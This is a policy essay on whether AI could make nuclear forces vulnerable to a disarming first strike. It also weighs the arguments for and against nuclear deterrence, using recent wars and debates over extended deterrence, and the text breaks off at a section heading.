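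Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead would need two to five years to turn it into a disarming capability. Counting from 2027, that means between 2029 and 2032. But a lead in AI research does not by itself give a state a lead in building satellites, and Pimpale notes that once design takes almost no effort, a programme moves only as fast as people can run its experiments. A software experiment may take an afternoon, but a new undersea sensor has to be tested at sea, which takes longer. The forecasts are therefore a much stronger reason to expect earlier designs than to expect earlier weapons.

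### Finding submarines

Each missile submarine can carry up to about 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack. Pimpale suggests searching for the submarines from space. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and laser sensors can detect even a stationary one down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

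Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made the opposing case on the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026. Winter-Levy accepted that AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and most underwater drones can't operate for long. The attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, while the defender jammed the attacker's sensors and played recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

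Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that even with better software, an algorithm sensitive enough to detect a very quiet submarine will also raise more false alarms. Suppose it searches a million patches of sea, ten of which contain submarines, and wrongly flags one empty patch in a thousand. Even if it finds all ten submarines, it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, and aircraft or ships would have to check each alert before the submarines moved.

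The newest detailed assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), also contradicts Pimpale. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection, and that the improvement is incremental. He considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

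Others disagree. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in *Transparent Oceans?*, an earlier study from the Australian National University, that submarines might be unable to counter future detection methods. An article from City St George's, University of London, describes networks of drones and sensors that are making submarines easier to detect. The South China Morning Post reports on a Chinese study in which an AI system for hunting submarines could cut a target's chance of escape to 5 per cent. The system relies partly on sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, so forces must already be near the submarine. Even if it worked that well everywhere, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten submarines would escape.

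The sceptics have the better evidence. Most of the opposing claims are about sensors that can detect a submarine under some conditions, which is much easier than following all of them for weeks. But Press warns against judging sensors one at a time, because navies use them together and practise for years on an opponent's patrols. The United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, and the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed its fleet was, so another country could also fail to notice that its submarines had become vulnerable.

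The Soviet case provides little evidence about American submarines today. In *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), two critics object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for including American submarines in their argument. Stefanick finds that Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect than American ones, and so operate close to home under the protection of aircraft, ships and mines. To reach them, the United States would have to send attack submarines into those waters. It had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and in a war it would need them for many other tasks.

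### Finding mobile launchers

AI is better suited to finding missiles on trucks. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and that pictures of China's launchers on parade in Beijing can be used to train the software. If the software narrows the area where a launcher might be, an attacker has less ground to bombard.

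But if the truck drives at 60 kilometres an hour for ten minutes after a satellite sees it, it could be anywhere within ten kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Roads and terrain reduce this area, but doubling either the speed or the delay quadruples it. A nuclear attacker could cover part of the area with large explosions, while a conventional attacker would need to update the missile's target in flight or send drones deep into a defended country to search for the truck on their own.

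The size of the country matters too. Lieber and Press studied satellite and radar coverage of North Korea's roads and found its launchers very exposed. Ludvik points out that this result does not carry over directly to Russia or China, as Lieber and Press admit in a footnote.

Pimpale reasonably replies that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime. A surprise attack could hit them there, along with bombers on airfields and submarines in port. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea.

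A leader has the least reason to attack in peacetime. The chance that the rival is about to strike is close to zero, so attacking first would make sense only if the attacker expected almost no retaliation. In a crisis that chance is higher, but the rival may already have moved launchers out of their garrisons and sent more submarines to sea. The most dangerous time may be the first hours of a crisis, before the defender has dispersed its forces. A leader who wanted to dominate a rival and did not fear attack might not wait for a crisis, but would still have to worry about retaliation.

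### Warning and command networks

An attacker could also try to keep surviving weapons from firing. Pimpale suggests launching nuclear missiles from submarines on a low trajectory, which could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. He estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a reply. An attacker with only conventional cruise missiles would have to hide them for much longer or disrupt the warning system.

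Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to take over a warning system, but could use AI to find flaws that let them delay or confuse it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure that this would be enough to disarm a nuclear force. Nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly, but the systems that transmit launch orders might be more vulnerable.

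The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, and some states' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Hackers would need lasting, undetected access to several separate networks. They also could not test their software on the real target, because a test might look like the start of an attack. A cyberattack could probably give other weapons time to strike, as in the American operations against Iran, but it probably could not disarm a nuclear force by itself.

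Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that an attack had destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### The chance that nothing survives

A weapon that is very likely to destroy one launcher may still be very unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose a state has N launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker destroys each of them with probability q. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is

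q^N

and the expected number of survivors is N × (1 − q).

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.90 | 4 | 1.5% |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 200 | 0.98 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 40 | 0.999 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 200 | 0.999 | 0.2 | 82% |

If an attacker facing 40 launchers raises its chance of destroying each one from 90 to 98 per cent, its chance of destroying all 40 rises from almost zero to nearly even. If the defender then builds another 160 launchers, the attacker's chance of destroying them all falls back to about where it started. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of the original 40, the attacker would need about a 99.87 per cent chance of destroying each one.

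Real launchers are not independent, because they share roads, communications, orders and designs. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a failure that prevents every launcher from firing, such as the collapse of the command network. When q is 0.90, the chance that no missile is launched becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.015

or about 11 per cent, up from 1.5. Here a shared weakness helps the attacker far more than a modest improvement in its weapons would, so separate communications and different kinds of launcher can be worth more to a defender than extra copies of the same one.

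The attacker's weapons have shared weaknesses too. They may all rely on the same satellites, maps and target-recognition software. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a decoy fools the software everywhere, the attack cannot be more than 90 per cent likely to succeed, however many weapons the attacker adds. AI may make this worse by making thousands of targeting decisions depend on one model.

Published estimates for real forces vary widely. In Lieber and Press's 2006 model, Russia lost its entire nuclear force, but the model used assumptions that Pimpale calls optimistic. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* estimated that at least about 450 Russian warheads would survive, and perhaps as many as 1,240. Both estimates are old, but the gap between them shows how much the results depend on assumptions about warning and alert levels that outsiders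 cannot check.

### Missile defence and Golden Dome

A missile defence can make up for an imperfect first strike. If an attacker destroys each of 40 launchers with probability q = 0.90, and its defence stops 80 per cent of the surviving warheads, the chance that any one launcher's warhead gets through is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 per cent. The chance would be the same with q = 0.98 and no defence.

Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, measured success by the probability that no warhead gets through, which is an extremely high standard. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. Against 200 warheads, they would stop about 24 at best. But if a first strike had left only ten, the United States could fire four interceptors at each one. That would give it a 96 per cent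 chance of stopping each warhead and about a 66 per cent chance of stopping all ten. A rival that fears losing most of its weapons in a first strike could therefore see the defence as a threat, even though it would stop few of the warheads in a full attack.

Press thinks such defences are becoming able to "mop up" the survivors. New American naval radars are about 35 times more sensitive than older ones, so a few ships can protect a much larger area. Longer-range radar also gives a defence time to fire, see whether it has hit, and fire again only if it missed. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of hitting and there is time for four shots, this would use about 1.7 interceptors per warhead on average, instead of the four needed to fire them all at once.

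The United States is pursuing a much larger defence called Golden Dome. Pimpale compares it with Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan for interceptors in orbit that the government abandoned because of its cost. Space-based interceptors could attack missiles soon after launch, but they circle the earth, so only a small share would be near the launch site at any time, which is why he thinks the attacker would need so many.

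Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a missile-defense system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. He thought it might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but certainly not Russia's. AI might help to predict a missile's path or tell warheads from decoys. But it would need reliable data on decoys, which rivals have good reason to hide or falsify. If each of the ten warheads in the example above came with nine convincing decoys, 44 interceptors would face 100 targets.

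Rivals can also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and a state could try to smuggle a nuclear device into a port. Winter-Levy therefore doubts that even a perfect missile defence would rule out retaliation. Golden Dome could still provoke an arms race long before it worked, because rivals planning their forces for the 2030s have to prepare for the system the United States says it wants.

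### What the defender can do

A defender does not have to match the attacker's AI to protect its launchers. It can put netting over roads, build tunnels, drive the launchers faster and jam radar satellites. In a war it could also destroy some of the satellites, though that would be a serious escalation.

Decoys are especially useful if the attacker is short of weapons. Suppose a state hides 40 real launchers among 160 decoys that the attacker cannot tell apart from them. An attacker with 100 weapons can strike only half of the 200 vehicles, so about 20 real launchers escape attack. With 200 weapons it could strike them all, but it would use 160 of those weapons on decoys. The decoys have to move, communicate and give off heat like real launchers, so they cost more than empty trucks but still much less than nuclear missiles.

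Pimpale expects the attacker to win this contest eventually, because better AI would let it respond to each countermeasure faster and more cheaply. But the defender does not need to improve as quickly. It needs only a few weapons to survive an attack that requires all of the attacker's systems to work together at one moment.

Many of the attacker's preparations would also be visible. Winter-Levy noted that rivals would see a country filling the oceans with sensors or building a vast missile defence, and would have years to respond. Better software for analysing data the attacker already collects would be much harder to notice. If AI improved very quickly, a defender's launchers could be temporarily exposed without the defender knowing. The Cold War submarine hunt shows that this can happen, although even then the United States had no reliable way to disarm the Soviet Union.

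Press recommends combining mobile and hardened weapons, since an attacker would have to solve different problems for each and get the timing right. He also warns against small, equal arsenals. Cold War cuts reduced both the targets and the warheads that could attack them. If conventional weapons can also destroy those targets, a treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons leaves fewer targets but just as many conventional weapons to attack them. In the table, going from 200 launchers to 40 with q at 0.98 raises the chance of a complete disarming strike from 1.8 to 45 per cent.

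### How certain an attacker would need to be

How certain an attacker must be of destroying an enemy's nuclear force depends on how much retaliation its leaders would accept. Most academic theorists of nuclear deterrence hold that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. American policy, however, has long included damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy can do if deterrence fails. On that view, the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 matters a great deal.

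Both positions make sense, but for different decisions. A leader who could keep the peace would need near certainty that a strike would work before risking several cities, while one convinced that a nuclear attack was coming might choose an imperfect strike because waiting looked worse. AI could therefore weaken first-strike stability without making a disarming strike reliable, since each extra launcher an attacker expects to destroy makes it more willing to strike first.

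The leader would also have to believe the estimate. A finding that an AI system had located every weapon would depend on the system having recognized every decoy. Lalwani asked whether a president would accept such a finding without question. A president might, given the record of automation bias (people's tendency to trust automated systems too much), but the consequences of being wrong would be more obvious than in any ordinary airstrike.

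More accurate nuclear weapons could weaken the nuclear taboo, the last of Pimpale's requirements. Press calculates that a warhead can do the same damage to a silo with one-eighth of the yield if its miss distance is halved, and with one sixty-fourth if it is quartered. Smaller warheads that explode in the air would produce little or no fallout. Pimpale estimates that deaths in the target country could fall from millions to tens of thousands, but this estimate holds only if almost nothing survives to retaliate. Conventional weapons would avoid the taboo, but they are worse at meeting most of the other requirements.

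Large, varied forces such as Russia's and America's are therefore unlikely to face a reliable disarming strike soon, especially a purely conventional one. Small forces are in more danger. North Korea has little territory to hide its launchers in, and Britain may have only one submarine at sea. But Ludvik found that in past crises between a small nuclear power and a much stronger one, the stronger state never carried out a disarming strike, although some considered it. He credits mainly conventional deterrence, but also alliances, norms and geography.

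## Arguments for and against keeping nuclear deterrence

For years to come, Russia and the United States can probably keep enough nuclear weapons safe from attack to be able to retaliate. That doesn't mean they should rely on nuclear deterrence, because it can fail even when the weapons are fully survivable. Adversaries may not believe the threat to retaliate, or keeping the weapons may lead to an accidental war.

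Supporters of keeping nuclear deterrence argue that nuclear retaliation would ruin any attacker, that a few surviving weapons are enough to do so, that the threat of retaliation therefore depends little on who has the better technology, and that allies without nuclear weapons rely on this threat. Opponents argue that accidents and misjudgement could cause a nuclear war, that many nuclear threats are too extreme for anyone to believe, that carrying them out would break humanitarian law, and that nuclear sites attract attack.

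### How a small chance of ruin can deter

The premise about ruin is the hardest to dispute, since missile defences remain weak and one large warhead can obliterate a city, as Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, points out. Suppose an attacker hopes to gain G, would lose D to nuclear retaliation, and puts the chance of retaliation at r. The threat deters the attacker if r × D is greater than G, which is to say when

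r > G / D

If an attacker values the prize at 10 and the damage from retaliation at 1,000, a chance of retaliation just over 1 per cent is enough to deter it. This is why Schelling could describe a nuclear threat as one that "leaves something to chance". The threat can deter a rival that worries the fighting might get out of control, even if the rival doubts that the state would calmly choose nuclear war.

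Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimates of G, D and r, which the defender can misjudge. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several senior French and German officials argued that an invasion would cost Moscow too much to be worth it. Chyba suspects that some of them assumed Vladimir Putin weighed costs as they did. A state that relies on nuclear threats has to make similar judgements about its rivals. Supporters can answer that nuclear weapons leave an unusually wide margin for error. If the attacker values the prize at five times what the defender assumed, the threshold in the example rises only from 1 to 5 per cent, so a threat that is likely to be real still deters, though an error of that size matters much more if the threat was doubtful to begin with.

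The next premise, that a few surviving weapons are enough, divides American strategists. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue that once a state can retaliate with unacceptable damage whatever its enemy does first, extra weapons add no security and may provoke an arms race. They examined four crises that advocates of superiority cite, including the Cuban missile crisis and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and concluded that the leaders making the decisions did not feel that a larger arsenal gave them leverage. On the other side, Matthew Kroenig's 2018 book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* defends superiority, and American plans for damage limitation still include pre-emptive strikes on enemy nuclear forces.

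Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, decline to settle this dispute because there have been so few crises in which anyone might plausibly have used nuclear weapons. They note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have never pursued the ability to destroy a rival's arsenal. Those seven governments evidently think a modest force is enough to protect their own territory. Preble and Ruiz also limit their argument to protecting a state's own territory, leaving out the protection of allies, where they consider the credibility problem much worse.

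Technical superiority matters to this calculation mainly if it lets the attacker destroy or intercept the weapons. If r is the chance that the state chooses to retaliate and s is the chance that at least one warhead survives and gets through, the chance of successful retaliation is r × s. A state would very probably answer a nuclear attack on its own cities, so r might be 90 per cent. Even if a rival's AI cut s to 50 per cent, the rival would still face a 45 per cent chance of retaliation, far above the 1 per cent that deters in the example. But if the state is threatening to use nuclear weapons on behalf of an ally, the attacker might put r at only 1.5 per cent. The same cut in s would lower the chance of retaliation to 0.75 per cent, which is too low to deter. Better technology would therefore undermine doubtful threats long before it undermined credible ones.

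### Accidents and the record since 1945

Supporters of nuclear weapons often appeal to history. In *Defending the Record on US Nuclear Deterrence*, Chilton (2018) contrasts the patchy record of conventional deterrence between great powers over the centuries with the absence of great-power war since 1945, though he allows that this may be a coincidence. Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear deterrence, had already answered this sort of argument on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013), writing that a century without a storm as large as Hurricane Sandy had not proved that one could never come.

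Some arithmetic shows how much the record is worth. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of getting through the next 77 years without one would have been

0.99^77

or about 46 per cent. At 3 per cent a year it would have been about 10 per cent, and at 5 per cent about 2. The long peace is thus good evidence that the yearly risk was not as high as 5 per cent, but it says very little against a risk of 1 per cent. Over a century, a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war.

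It is also unclear what nuclear weapons prevented. Chyba notes that historians with access to some of the archives still disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever intended to invade Western Europe. Some of the worst Cold War crises, such as those over Berlin and Cuba, might not have happened without nuclear weapons.

Some of the close calls depended on one person. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Preble and Ruiz found at least one crisis in which nuclear use depended on an individual's judgement, through a mechanism that no head of state controlled.

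States could reduce this danger without giving up their weapons, for instance by abandoning launch on warning. But deterrence depends partly on the fear of losing control, so a state that made accidental escalation impossible would also weaken deterrence. Peters and Glickman (2026) accept this in *The Nuclear Force of Necessity*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation. They recommend "optimal instability", meaning enough danger to make a rival reluctant to start a war, but not enough to give either side a reason to panic in a crisis.

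It is hard to see how anyone would measure the right amount. Chyba cites a study of more than 63,000 judgements by almost 1,900 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. When the officials called a statement 100 per cent certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### Threats too extreme to believe

Acton and Panda think that nuclear threats lack credibility in many situations and are most credible when a state's existence is in danger. Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons to defend the four Ukrainian regions that Russia annexed in 2022, but Ukraine has kept trying to liberate them, and in 2024 it also seized part of Russia's Kursk region.

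One reason for disbelief is the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons even where they would be militarily useful. Its hardest recent test came in the autumn of 2022, when Russian troops were retreating. According to press reports that Chyba cites, American intelligence thought the chance of Russian nuclear use might rise as high as 50 per cent. In *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, Gottemoeller (2026), NATO's deputy secretary-general until 2019, attributes Putin's restraint to his own military advisers and to pressure from China, India and, privately, Washington.

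The taboo against using nuclear weapons makes the world safer, but it weakens any threat to use them first, because a rival who trusts the taboo will think the threat is very unlikely to be carried out (r close to zero). It does much less to weaken a threat to retaliate against a nuclear attack, since the attacker would already have broken the taboo. Strengthening the taboo therefore conflicts with using nuclear threats to deter conventional attacks.

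Peters and Glickman want to make limited threats more believable by giving the president smaller options. They propose fitting nuclear warheads to two existing weapons, the air-launched JASSM-ER cruise missile and a ground-launched hypersonic missile, and deploying 25 of each in Europe and the Pacific. Russia already has a large lead in such weapons, and Putin boasted in June 2026 that Europeans were "more or less defenseless" against them, according to War on the Rocks.

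Acton and Panda had already rejected the idea that more low-yield weapons would help. About 425 deployed American warheads have lower-yield settings. They write that if these fail to impress foreign leaders, it is almost certainly because those leaders doubt a president would use them to defend an ally, and new weapons would only give the president more options to decline. That seems right when the threat is weak for political reasons. The argument is a weaker answer to the worry that an enemy could use one small nuclear weapon and leave the United States with no proportionate reply, but the existing 425 warheads address much of that worry.

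Another objection comes from international humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate these rules, but it could not decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake. A nuclear threat is also easiest to believe in that situation, whereas a threat to destroy cities over a border province is implausible and very hard to defend in law.

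The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans these weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it. Sanders-Zakre (2026), in *The Illusion of Nuclear Deterrence*, urges European governments to join, partly because fighting between India and Pakistan suggests that nuclear deterrence is an unreliable safeguard. Supporters of deterrence usually reply that the threat exists so that nobody has to carry it out. That reply depends on evidence that deterrence works, and three recent wars have added evidence on both sides.

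### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks that its agents had parked nearby. The South China Morning Post reported that Ukraine said it used 117 drones against four bases. The main targets were heavy bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

Ukraine launched this attack despite an explicit nuclear threat. Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine the previous November and had warned that an attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. *The Kremlin's Nuclear Rhetoric Failed*, from the Ukrainian think tank USCC, quotes a clause that allows a nuclear response after reliable information about a "massive launch" of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. Read literally, the clause did not cover this attack, because the drones took off inside Russia.

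The damage was smaller than Ukraine claimed. Its security service put the damage at 41 aircraft and more than $7 billion, according to CBS News (2025). Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reports a US estimate that up to 20 aircraft were hit and about 10 destroyed. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed aircraft and that drone footage suggested as many as 23. Even the lowest estimate is a serious loss. Starchak's *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (2025) counts at least seven Tu-95MS bombers among the destroyed aircraft, and Russia builds only one strategic bomber a year.

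Russia responded with conventional weapons, attacking Kyiv with 400 drones and 40 missiles. According to Gottemoeller, it did not even make new open nuclear threats.

The attack did little to weaken Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike. Starchak writes that bombers make up only 12 or 13 per cent of Russia's long-range nuclear missiles and aircraft, and that years of using them to launch conventional missiles at Syria and Ukraine had turned them into ordinary military targets. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, says in Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* (2025) that Russian retaliation relies on land-based and submarine missiles, and that bombers have "at best a supporting role".

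Podvig also noticed that Ukraine seemed to hit only the types of bomber that Russia was using against it. Ukraine apparently did not hit the Tu-160, which has reportedly taken no part in Russia's attacks. Respect for the nuclear threat could explain this, but so could bad luck, since a truck carrying drones reportedly caught fire on its way to another major bomber base.

Nuclear deterrence seems to have made Russia's bombers easier to hit. Starchak explains that Russian planners thought an attack on them unlikely because it might provoke a nuclear response. That was one reason they left the aircraft parked close together in the open, even after drones damaged two at Engels air base in 2022. The defence minister did not publicly promise shelters until July 2024, and the model he saw days before the attack showed a half-open fabric hangar that would not have stopped a drone. Russia relied on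 the threat of retaliation when cheap physical protection would have worked better.

### India, Pakistan and outside mediators

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and attacked it on 7 May, although Pakistan has always refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first. Pakistan struck back, even though India also has nuclear weapons. The fighting lasted four days, and each government's account of the other's losses is hard to trust. Pakistan said it had shot down at least five Indian fighters, and India's air force chief later said India had shot down five Pakistani fighters and one larger aircraft.

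The two nuclear arsenals did not prevent the war, but they may have helped to end it. Gottemoeller argues that the danger of nuclear escalation brings in outside powers. The United States helped to arrange the ceasefire, and China says that it helped too. This benefit of nuclear weapons depends on another country being alarmed enough to step in. It could also encourage recklessness, since a government that expects mediation within days may feel freer to start fighting.

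### Iranian missiles near Dimona

Most analysts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, but its government has never confirmed this, and the threat to use them is implicit. Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and Hezbollah, the Houthis and Iran have all fired missiles at it since.

On 21 March 2026, Iranian missiles hit Dimona and Arad, the largest towns near Israel's main nuclear research centre. Israel tried and failed to intercept them, according to Fortune (2026). Michigan Public's *Trump threatens to 'obliterate' Iran's power plants* (2026) reports that the health ministry counted 64 people injured in Dimona and about 116 in Arad.

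Gottemoeller writes that Iran targeted the reactor itself, and that Israel's nuclear deterrent has become "a magnet for attack". The public evidence about the target is less clear. *Strikes Near Israel's Nuclear Research Center Mark New Phase of War* (2026) reports that at least one missile landed close to the centre, but that nothing establishes that the facility was hit. The International Atomic Energy Agency detected no damage or abnormal radiation.

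Iran called its missile strike on Dimona a response to an attack on its Natanz enrichment plant earlier that day (AP, 2026). *Dimona residents take stock after Iran missile strike* (Krämer, 2026) found that residents had long thought living near the nuclear centre kept them safe, but they were wrong. However, Iran has no nuclear weapons, and its nuclear sites have suffered much heavier attacks than Israel's. A nuclear site seems to attract attack because the enemy sees value in hitting it, whether or not its owner has a nuclear deterrent.

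### Are nuclear threats losing their force?

Gottemoeller argues that states and armed groups in these wars are acting as if nuclear powers will not carry out their threats. She concludes that deterrence by punishment is weakening and that deterrence by denial may become more valuable. She recommends spending less on new missiles, submarines and bombers and more on protecting their bases. She also wants states to pledge not to attack one another's nuclear sites.

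She also concedes that the traditional theory still holds between NATO and Russia, perhaps because the United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads. Since 2022, NATO has increased its aid to Ukraine in careful steps to avoid provoking Russia, and Russia has attacked Western arms shipments only after they entered Ukraine. She wants the existing nuclear powers to keep their weapons for now, mainly to deter one another, but she disagrees with people who expect the weapons to do more than that.

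One reply to her is that none of these attacks was the kind nuclear weapons exist to deter. Ukraine did not threaten Russia's survival or its ability to launch a second strike. India stopped after four days, and Iran's missiles injured about 180 people in two towns. In *How Serious a Threat Is Russia's New Nuclear Doctrine?*, published before Spider's Web, Gabuev (2024) described the same limit. Russia's arsenal protected it from large-scale NATO involvement, but the West was increasing its involvement below that level.

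This reply is mostly right, but it overlooks Moscow's attempt to extend its nuclear deterrence to such attacks. According to the French research institute Ifri (2025), Russia backed its threats with concrete measures from 2023 and lowered its stated threshold for nuclear use to make those threats credible again. Less than seven months after the new doctrine came out, Ukraine destroyed some of Russia's bombers. Although Russia's nuclear weapons did not fail at their central task, they failed to deter a kind of attack that Russia had publicly meant them to deter.

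The wars are also a biased sample, since they include attacks that happened despite a nuclear threat but not attacks that a threat prevented. NATO has never sent its armies into Ukraine, and nuclear weapons are a likely reason. Russia's restraint towards NATO is harder to interpret because, as Chyba points out, Russia would lose a conventional war with the alliance and might have held back anyway.

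Chyba raises the possibility that China has concluded that Russia's nuclear signals did constrain the West, which is nearly the opposite of Gottemoeller's lesson. He quotes the political scientist Mark Bell, who describes Russia's arsenal as a shield behind which the country can commit aggression, an argument against nuclear weapons based on the premise that they deter.

### American protection and its doubters

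Extended deterrence is a promise to use one's own forces, including nuclear ones, to protect an ally. The United States has made such promises to more than 30 countries. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026) explains why these promises are hard to believe. In a war over an ally, the survival of the ally and perhaps the aggressor is at stake, but America's is not unless it chooses to join in. Preble and Ruiz repeat the old question of whether the United States would really "trade Boston for Berlin".

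Washington has tried to answer it in several ways since the Cold War. It stationed thousands of troops in allied countries, so that an invader would have to kill Americans at the outset. It gave some European allies a part in nuclear planning and in delivering American bombs. It also sought ways to destroy or intercept enemy missiles, so that a president could defend an ally without losing the United States. All of these raise r. But the ability to destroy or intercept missiles also threatens Russia's and China's ability to retaliate, so extended deterrence destabilizes relations between the great powers even as it protects smaller ones.

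Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press now think the US promise to defend its allies with nuclear weapons is losing credibility. The Dickey Center's *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026), a notice from their own institute, summarises their warning that vulnerable allies may rush to build nuclear arsenals unless the United States reforms its strategy. The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Umbrella is Bent, Not Broken* gives more of their reasoning. During the Cold War, the United States feared that the Soviet Union might overturn the global balance of power. Today the threats are regional, because Russia is mainly interested in its neighbours and North Korea in its regime's survival. The United States therefore has less reason to risk nuclear war with either of them for an ally thousands of miles away.

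The Cipher Brief replies that the United States still protects Europe with its nuclear weapons. About 100 American nuclear bombs remain in Europe, with no plan to remove them, and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told NATO defence ministers that the United States would keep providing its nuclear deterrent. Van Hooft says that the 2026 National Defense Strategy keeps the American nuclear commitment to NATO, but The Cipher Brief says that the strategy doesn't explicitly mention extended deterrence.

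These replies show that the weapons and the official promise are in place, but Lind and Press's doubt is about American interests. Recent American behaviour has strengthened that doubt. In early 2026, the Trump administration threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally, and it later threatened to leave the alliance because its members would not send ships to the Persian Gulf.

A larger American arsenal would probably not strengthen extended deterrence. Albessard (2026) argues that the main weakness of extended deterrence is allies' fear of abandonment, and that a build-up aimed at Russian and Chinese nuclear forces would undermine stability without resolving that fear. Van Hooft and Chyba also consider political commitment more important than the details of the arsenal.

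Allies do therefore rely on nuclear deterrence, but on its weakest kind, which may still be better than none. Rühle (2026), in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that American protection makes allies less inclined to seek nuclear weapons, despite its credibility problems. If that protection ended, South Korea or Poland might want their own nuclear weapons, and each new nuclear state would add another set of warning systems, commanders and possible accidents. Gottemoeller tells such countries that nuclear weapons would not protect them from conventional attack. Leaders in Seoul or Warsaw might answer that they fear invasion more than drones, and that no nuclear state was conquered in any of the three wars.

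### If one state gains a large lead in AI

Goldstein and Salib consider what would happen if one state developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, before its rivals. That state might win almost any conventional war. They argue that the result depends less on which state wins the AI race than on whether nuclear deterrence still works afterward.

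In the first case, nuclear deterrence survives. The state leading in AI still cannot invade its nuclear-armed rivals or dictate terms to them, because they could destroy it in return. But it can win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers back opposing sides or one of them fights the other's partner. By convention, these wars are fought without nuclear weapons, so the side with the better conventional forces can usually expect to win. For example, if China led, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and it would lose the power to police the globe.

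Goldstein and Salib suggest that wars might become much more common in this world without much increase in the risk of all-out nuclear war. Their view of the nuclear risk seems too hopeful. Russia responded to its difficulties in Ukraine by lowering its stated threshold for nuclear use, and a nuclear power that kept losing proxy wars to a rival's AI would have a strong motive to do the same. If the losses came close to its own territory, it might actually be willing to use nuclear weapons at that lower threshold.

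If AI instead lets the leading state disable its rivals' nuclear forces, that state could demand tribute or annex territory. Its rivals would foresee this and try to prevent it, and Goldstein and Salib list some alarming methods. A state that feared a drone would assassinate its leader could authorise more people to launch. It could build a "dead hand" that fires automatically if someone stops sending a coded signal. It could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which missile defence could not prevent, in the hope that the damage to the climate would ruin everyone. Each method would protect the threat of retaliation but make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely.

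Governments would not know whether their nuclear forces were still safe. A state that wrongly believed its submarines had become detectable would have the same reason to build a dead hand as a state whose submarines really had. Rivals of a leading AI power might therefore take the most dangerous steps before their nuclear forces were actually vulnerable.

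## Replacing nuclear weapons entirely with conventional ones

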